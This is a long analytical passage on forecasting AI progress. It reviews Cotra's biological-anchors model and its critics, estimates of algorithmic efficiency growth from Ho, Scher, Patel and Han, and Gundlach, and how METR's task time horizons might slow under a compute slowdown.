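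Hobbhahn also entered his own values. His best guess was that efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, where Cotra had used 2 to 3.5. He lowered the compute that a model would need relative to the brain, shifted weight away from the evolution and genome anchors, and got a median of 2036. His more aggressive version, in which efficiency still grew no more than 2x a year, gave 2032.

He wrongly expected a slower fall in compute prices than Cotra did. By December 2023 he had changed his mind, because his data had left out the lower-precision arithmetic and specialised circuits that AI developers use. His own median was by then 2030 or earlier. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, also moved her median earlier, from about 2050 to 2040. She recalled that her 2020 model had given roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

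A fixed growth rate leaves out uncertainty about the rate and changes in it over time. Let G be the gap in orders of magnitude and r the yearly growth in the same unit, so that r = log₁₀ g, where g is the yearly growth factor. If r is known and never changes, the arrival time is exactly T = G / r.

Now suppose the rate is constant but the forecaster doesn't know it, and can only give it a mean μ and a standard deviation s. For small errors, the standard deviation of the arrival time is about

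T · s / μ.

An error of 25% in the rate gives an error of about 25% in the time remaining.

If the forecaster knows today's rate but the rate drifts, the uncertainty grows differently. Suppose r moves up or down each year by a random amount with standard deviation σ. A change in the first year affects growth in every later year, a change in the second year affects all but one, and so on. After n years the variance of total growth is σ² · (n² + (n−1)² + … + 1), or roughly σ²n³/3. The standard deviation of the arrival time is then about

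(σ / μ) · √(T³ / 3).

Temporary fluctuations add much less uncertainty. If growth is above average one year and below it the next, with no lasting change, most of the deviations cancel, and the standard deviation is only (s / μ) · √T.

The table gives the standard deviation of the arrival date in years, using illustrative values. Setting μ = 0.556 means growth of 3.6x a year. With s = 0.14, one standard deviation either way gives growth of 2.6x or 5.0x. With σ = 0.05, the growth factor typically shifts by about 12% from one year to the next.

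| Growth rate | Expected in 5 years | Expected in 21.6 years | Expected in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary fluctuations around a known average | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Constant but unknown | 1.3 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Known today, then drifting | 0.6 | 5.2 | 8.5 |

Measuring the current rate well removes most of the uncertainty about a date five years away, but even a perfect measurement leaves a standard deviation of more than eight years for a date thirty years away, because the rate has more time to change. When the starting rate is unknown and the rate also drifts, the two variances add, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.5 years for the 21.6-year forecast.

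These formulas also understate the chance of very late dates. If the growth rate is constant but unknown, growth one standard deviation faster brings arrival forward from 21.6 years to about 17, while growth one standard deviation slower delays it to about 29. If the rate drifts, it can fall close to zero, and the gap may then never close.

Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified efficiency as a crucial input and given more weight to early dates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. But Epoch AI later reported that efficiency grew 3x a year, which halves the compute requirement every 7.6 months. The fastest halving time Cotra cited was 13 months, so a range fitted to her sources would have excluded Epoch AI's rate. To include it, she would have needed a distribution that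 extended well beyond the published results, on the grounds that nobody had yet measured efficiency in large language models.

### Objections to the model's structure

Some critics thought better estimates of growth rates would not have fixed the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement becomes affordable, even one based on rerunning evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model was still useful for calculating a date from this one. He also thought developers were on course to reach human-level AI before Moore's law ran out.

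Nostalgebraist noted, almost in passing, that Cotra's dates also depended on a forecast of algorithmic progress that she had based largely on one paper about image classifiers. This criticism has held up better. Alexander concedes that Nostalgebraist was right about the general problem that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the anchors themselves. He saw no reason why the amount of computation in a brain, or in all of evolution, should indicate how much a machine would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no steady efficiency rate could represent. *Bio Anchors*, an archived copy of Alexander's 2022 review, includes a test Yudkowsky proposed. If algorithms had become 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers should be able to match any result from 2021 by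 running the older methods with 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false.

Holden Karnofsky answered for Open Philanthropy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He regarded the model as a tool for informing views about dates and did not claim it was a complete forecast. This fairly describes what Cotra wrote, but it doesn't answer the objection that the anchors were arbitrary. Alexander offers a more practical defence, which is that the extreme anchors largely cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates.

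Alexander argues that Cotra's approach to new methods has mostly held up. AI has improved through larger scale and steadily better algorithms, and nothing since 2020 has made effective compute useless as a measure. He treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a visible but modest departure from this pattern. Someone closer to Yudkowsky's view could give them more weight, since they let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with LSTMs also supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. If the gain from a better design grows with scale, no single multiplier can convert compute used with the old design into its equivalent with the new one.

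Yudkowsky also argued for earlier dates without needing to know which method would succeed. Either deep learning would succeed before the 2050s, or researchers would probably find a faster method in the meantime. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically sound, although progress so far has come through deep learning.

Alexander's view is that the structure was sound and one badly estimated parameter made the result wrong. This is a reasonable summary for Cotra's model, though part of Alexander's evidence is that the corrected dates match what forecasters believed in 2026, and those forecasters could be wrong too. It fits Davidson's model less well, because the revised estimate of present automation moved that model's date even more than the new growth rates did.

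Cotra may also have treated the gap between algorithms and the brain as fixed without noticing. To estimate that gap in 2020, she looked at how human designs perform against natural ones, such as artificial kidneys against real kidneys and solar panels against leaves. She concluded that the algorithms were 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet if efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, as in the worked example, algorithms improve 256-fold in twenty years, which is almost the entire gap she estimated.

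## Measuring algorithmic efficiency since 2020

Raising Cotra's assumed efficiency growth from about 1.3x to 3x a year brings the date for her medium-horizon anchor forward by twelve years. But since 2024, researchers' estimates of efficiency growth in language models have ranged from 1.6x to about 60x a year.

Part of this spread comes from measurement error, and the rest from differences in what the researchers measured. The growth rate of efficiency seems to depend on the size of the training run and on whether a developer is reaching a capability for the first time or reproducing it.

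### How researchers estimate efficiency growth

Researchers measure efficiency indirectly, by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need for the same result. The cleanest way is to retrain models of both kinds and record how much compute each needs to reach a given score, as Hernandez and Brown did with image classifiers. This lets researchers control what changes between runs, but the cost limits it to small models.

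Another method uses models that developers have already published. The researcher fits a scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from compute, and adds a time term. In simplified form, performance then depends on

C · g^t,

where C is training compute, t the time in years and g the yearly growth factor in efficiency. The researcher looks for the g that best fits the historical record.

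Researchers can also measure algorithmic efficiency without such an equation. They pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to those models' compute over time. Often only a handful of models qualify.

### Estimates from published models

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law with a time term to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Ho reviews the evidence, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on a recalculation with newer data. Bengio and colleagues cite a far narrower range of 2x to 6x.

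Ho also concedes that his method is flawed because its equation assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. If developers with more compute also had better algorithms and data, the fit cannot separate the two effects. Parker Whitfill has argued that true growth in algorithmic efficiency could be as much as nine times slower.

The assumption that all developers use compute equally efficiently appears to be wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for a given capability differed by up to 61x between developers because of their own technology. Improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by only 7.5x over the whole period the paper covered.

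*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It then relates each model's capability to its training compute F:

capability = k · ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, the paper compares Meta's Llama models of different sizes within each generation, where the training recipe is the same. The average k is 0.168 and Δb is 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

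| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

Each row is based on four models. With a smaller k, less of the past progress is attributed to compute and more to b, and the denominator of the exponent is also smaller. Llama 3.1 therefore has a large influence on the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats that family with suspicion but found no strong reason to exclude it. The other two families alone would give 4x to 5x, fairly close to the older estimate.

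Ho has raised his own best guess to 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He finds the implications hard to believe. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10x annual gain would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not that different. He suspects much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few inventions that work better at larger scale.

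### Catching up with the frontier

Forecasting when a new capability will arrive requires an estimate of frontier progress, the rate at which new algorithms improve the best models at a given level of compute. This is hard to measure because nobody has trained models using 2012 algorithms and 2026 levels of compute. Catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute.

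Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level is falling, in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on extreme risks from AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he drew a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each of several capability levels. He took the levels from Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks. The compute requirement fell 16x a year on the median line and 57x on an average weighted by his confidence in each line, which he rounded to 60x.

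The individual lines vary widely. At an index score of 45, the requirement appears to fall 30,000x a year. At 50 it appears to fall only 2.1x, but that line connects two models released five weeks apart. A commenter objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and got a weighted average of 44x, while the median was still 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method overstated catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.

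Despite their argument, the two made fairly similar forecasts. Scher expected a 20x efficiency gain over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The commenter predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13x by September 2026, from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23.

Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress because later developers can learn from a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's compute, so they record a huge efficiency gain. But distillation cannot help a developer reach a capability that no model has yet. Someone who used 16x or 60x in a forecast like Cotra's would be wrongly assuming that distillation speeds up progress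 towards new capabilities.

### What retraining experiments found

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained small models using a published recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by 12x, and switching recipes cut it by 3.7x. With both changes together, efficiency grew only 1.57x a year.

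A gain of 1.57x a year compounds to about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44x. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap heavily, much like the algorithmic improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is below 3x. Their models were too small to benefit from some inventions, their ten benchmarks were easy, and they did not test synthetic or newly collected data. They also argue that model research did more to make huge training runs possible than to save compute on small ones.

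Gundlach and colleagues tested directly whether efficiency gains depend on scale. They describe a gain as a function f(C), where a result that takes C FLOP with the old method takes C / f(C) FLOP with the new one. A forecast with a single multiplier assumes that f(C) is the same for every C.

They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They varied a small Transformer's activation function, encoding of word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimiser. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

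They then trained three families of models in a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" version with four components put back to roughly their 2017 form, and an LSTM. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family and fitted the best results to

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α).

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach on the text. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss above that minimum.

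| Model family | α | A |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

As training runs get larger, the two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the inventions that distinguish them save a roughly constant share of compute. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needed about 8 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

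Gundlach and colleagues identified another gain that depends on scale. Kaplan scaling, the advice from 2020, was to put most extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that developers should increase model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using published equations, without measuring it. It is 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

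At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year, compared with 22,000x in Ho's 2024 study. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360x gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain is only about 20x, or roughly 1.3x a year, which is coincidentally the rate Cotra used.

The total is very uncertain because it depends on extrapolating the LSTM curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x, respectively. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers, and equal effort might have produced better LSTMs.

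### Why one multiplier fails small and large developers

Setting the fitted losses of the LSTM and the modern Transformer equal gives the efficiency gain from switching between them:

f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28.

| Compute the LSTM needs (FLOP) | Efficiency gain | Compute the Transformer needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7x | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 26x | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| 10^20 | 96x | 1.0 × 10^18 |
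| 10^22 | 350x | 2.9 × 10^19 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments. Suppose a forecaster assumes a 96x gain both for a small developer who wants to match an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP and for a large developer who wants to match one trained with 10^22 FLOP. The small developer will need almost four times as much compute as forecast, and the large developer will need only slightly more than a quarter of the forecast amount. Changing the multiplier to reduce one error would increase the other.

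Scale dependence can also make it look as if new algorithms are still being invented. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The series involves no new inventions, yet it becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x.

Even the constant 2x may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute, reaching 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a literature review and small experiments, which likewise found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

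Better data, by contrast, may help large models less than small ones. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less at larger sizes because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over a recent year with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by inventions that depend on scale.

It is also unclear what would happen if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past experiments cannot settle this, since frontier developers have never had to work with a fixed budget.

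### Price per token and cost per task

Forecasts of deployment depend on the cost of running a model. Providers usually quote a price per token, but what matters to a user is the cost of getting a task done. If the user repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the average cost is

price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate.

Suppose the price per token falls by a factor of 10, but a new model writes eight times as many tokens because it reasons at length, and its success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The cost per completed task then falls by only half.

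The training methods behind reasoning models save a lot of pretraining compute but, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, substantially raise inference costs. The same change can therefore look like a large efficiency gain in a study of training and a much smaller gain, or even a loss, in a study of the cost of completing tasks.

Estimates of inference progress also vary widely. The price declines of 9x to 900x a year that Epoch AI reported in 2025 partly reflect cheaper hardware and competition between providers. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, tried to remove both effects by using only open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Its estimate was about 3x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *From AGI to ASI* describes inference gains as similar to the 6x estimated for training.

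Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same work by Gundlach and colleagues to put the rate at 3.2x a year for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He warns that the estimate rests on a few open models over a short period. A forecaster who models hardware separately should start from a figure like this, because the raw price declines include the effect of cheaper chips, which would then be counted twice. But a fixed score on short questions is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on a task that takes a person several days.

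Scher and his commenter disagreed about how much running costs matter for risk. Scher argued that today's tasks cost so little to run that, if one of them were catastrophically dangerous, the expense would hardly stop anyone. The commenter accepted this but thought models were still far from being that dangerous, and that it was better to track the cost of economically useful tasks.

### What to enter in a forecast

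The forecaster first has to decide which kind of efficiency the question is about and should then enter a range. The table gives starting points.

| Question | What to enter | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the best models gain a new capability? | Training efficiency at the frontier | 10x (Epoch AI) | 2x to 50x |
| When can others afford to train a model with an existing capability? | Catch-up progress | 20x (Scher) | 2x to 200x |
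| How much work can a fixed stock of chips do? | Inference efficiency | 2.5x (Tadepalli) | 1.5x to 7.5x |

The first two rows are personal judgements with 80% intervals. Tadepalli pooled his inference estimate with three estimates for training, which lowered the central value from 3.2x. The frontier range should probably extend down to about 1.5x, because Patel and Han measured 1.57x in the most controlled comparison of complete recipes and data. But their experiment left out post-training, so 1.57x is a poor central estimate for current models.

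Estimates of efficiency growth vary so widely that choosing a different one can change a forecast's conclusion. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. The acceleration continued in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

Efficiency growth should also respond to compute growth. One simple way to model this is

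g_E = a · g_C^θ,

where g_E and g_C are the yearly growth factors of efficiency and training compute, a is the efficiency growth that would continue if compute stayed fixed, and θ is the strength of the scale effect. Forethought, using an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. That suggests roughly half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, depended on larger training runs.

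If efficiency grows 3x a year while compute grows 5x, and half of the efficiency growth depends on scale, then a is about 1.73 and θ about 0.34. If compute growth then slowed to 2x a year, efficiency growth would fall to about 2.2x and effective compute would grow 4.4x a year. A forecast that kept efficiency growth at 3x would predict 6x, and after three years its estimate of effective compute would be too high by a factor of 2.6. If most progress comes from better data, however, θ could be close to zero and efficiency would keep growing at 3x, so the forecaster should run both cases.

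## METR's time horizons under a compute slowdown

A compute slowdown holds back AI capability because developers train smaller models than they otherwise would. If efficiency growth depends partly on compute growth, their algorithms also improve more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of capability. It projects that AI able to complete month-long software tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the existing trend continues.

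METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. METR's best-known chart plots each model's time horizon against the model's release date. The chart doesn't show compute, but extending its trend line assumes that compute, research effort and everything else that lengthened the horizon will keep growing as before.

### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on a set of tasks and ran AI agents on the same ones. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR then fits a curve for each model, which can be written as

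p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b).

The horizon describes task difficulty, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closest to those of a new hire or freelancer, since the experts had little background on each task. A two-hour horizon means even odds on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

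### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The last column gives the newer doubling times as yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks | Growth per year |
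|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Growth in time horizons clearly sped up around 2024, but the estimated size of the change depends on the tasks and the date of the estimate. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, a much gentler acceleration. METR's new tasks then made the trend steeper by lowering its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates.

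Some of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached about 40 minutes in late 2024, so most of the growth between them fell in the range where difficulty hardly rose. This flat range can't explain the continued fast growth from one hour to twelve.

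By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR could measure. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Its suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

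On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours only around June 2027.

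The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons for work inside AI companies are also shorter than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That puts their 50% horizon at a few hours at most, far below a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at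 Google, and that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. He also found much slower growth at that success rate. AI may therefore reach month-long tasks on METR's scale before it can do a month of a researcher's job.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A · C),

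where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is some smooth function. Let r stand for a yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so that r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The equation then implies

r_Y = γ · (r_C + r_A),

where γ is roughly the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

Efficiency has to come from somewhere, and in this model it comes from experiments. With E for experimental compute,

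dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

r_A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

If efficiency grows too fast for the experiments behind it, A^β rises faster than E^λ and efficiency growth slows. If efficiency grows too slowly, the opposite happens. The growth rate settles where the two rise at the same pace, which means

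r_A = (λ/β) · r_E.

With compute growing as fast as it has been, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any deviation from this rate disappears within months.

They then assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate r_R. Substituting into the equation for r_Y gives

r_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · r_R.

Horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If λ and β are fixed, γ must then have been constant as well, which is true only if F is a power law. As long as the power law holds, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving compute growth doubles the time the horizon takes to double. (Halving applies to the logarithmic rate, so growth of 5x a year becomes about 2.2x.)

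Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Doubling training compute with the same algorithms would then lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.37. Doubling all research compute would eventually lengthen it by a factor of 1.85, because the extra experiments would also lead to better algorithms.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the power law holds, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line among models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues could check this prediction.

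They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks. This gave 30 data points. They fitted a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, but one slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

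The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the bigger models with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla equation to replace each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. This raised R-squared to 0.949.

This is decent support for a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. One of them, Llama 3.1, had unusual returns to compute that raised the efficiency estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The test also doesn't cover the other half of the model, in which experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve.

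The slope provides another estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency. Subtracting the part of horizon growth that training compute explains leaves efficiency growth of about 3.5x a year, including post-training, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

### The projected delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth stays at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows.

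If compute growth slows, AI systems would be able to complete week-long tasks at 50% reliability about two years later than if the trend continued, and month-long tasks four years later. Month-long tasks at 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. The delays are longer for more demanding targets because more of the remaining progress has to happen after growth has slowed.

As a simpler example, suppose the horizon is 12 hours, as METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, and doubles every four months. To reach a working month, or about 167 hours, it has to double log₂(167/12) = 3.8 times. Counting from February 2026, that takes about 15 months on the trend (May 2027) and 30 months if compute growth halves immediately (August 2028). The table adds a case in which growth halves after a year.

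| Target | Doublings needed | Trend continues | Growth halves after a year | Growth halves at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months | 47 months | 59 months |

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so on the trend the time horizon reaches 167 hours, or one month of work, in 5 to 20 months. This 15-month spread from uncertainty about the starting horizon is as large as the delay from halving compute growth. If the forecast instead starts from the 40-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the horizon reaches one month of work in about 7 months on the trend and 15 months if compute growth halves.

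These dates are all well before 2033, mainly because the example uses the faster growth since 2024. Whitfill and colleagues fitted their trend to OpenAI's models from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled about every seven months. A forecaster could accept their argument about proportionality but reject their dates.

### Research without more compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than human or AI researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without extra compute.

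An appendix relaxes the assumption for human researchers. With staff growing 1.6x a year, as at OpenAI, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The same equations imply that if compute growth fell from 5x to 2.2x a year, AI labour would have to make the effective research workforce grow more than 8x a year to avoid any slowdown in horizon growth.

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused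 the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but called that share very uncertain.

If METR is right, capability growth can nearly double without a matching change in training compute growth, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between the two. But the model also includes experimental compute, and faster growth in experimental compute would speed up algorithmic progress too. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow,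 which would make the later speed-up look larger.

### Changes in the power law and in compute shares

The slight levelling off among the largest Llama and Qwen models could mean that extra compute brings gradually smaller gains. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, and R-squared rose again, to 0.972. With diminishing returns, the projected delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

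The doubling time of METR's time horizon shortened after 2024 while frontier training compute kept growing at about 5x a year, so each doubling of compute has come with a larger gain in the horizon than before. Post-training for reasoning probably contributed, but its rapid growth should slow once it accounts for much of training compute. If so, a forecaster who assumes the 2024 to 2026 ratio of horizon growth to compute growth will continue would be extrapolating from a temporary boost.

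The assumption that training and experiments take fixed shares of compute is another weak point. Whitfill and colleagues show that their formula still works if training and experimental compute grow at different rates, provided the two shares are in the right balance. With λ/β at 0.95, that balance is close to half and half. Final training runs take only about a tenth of OpenAI's compute, so the formula works there only if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

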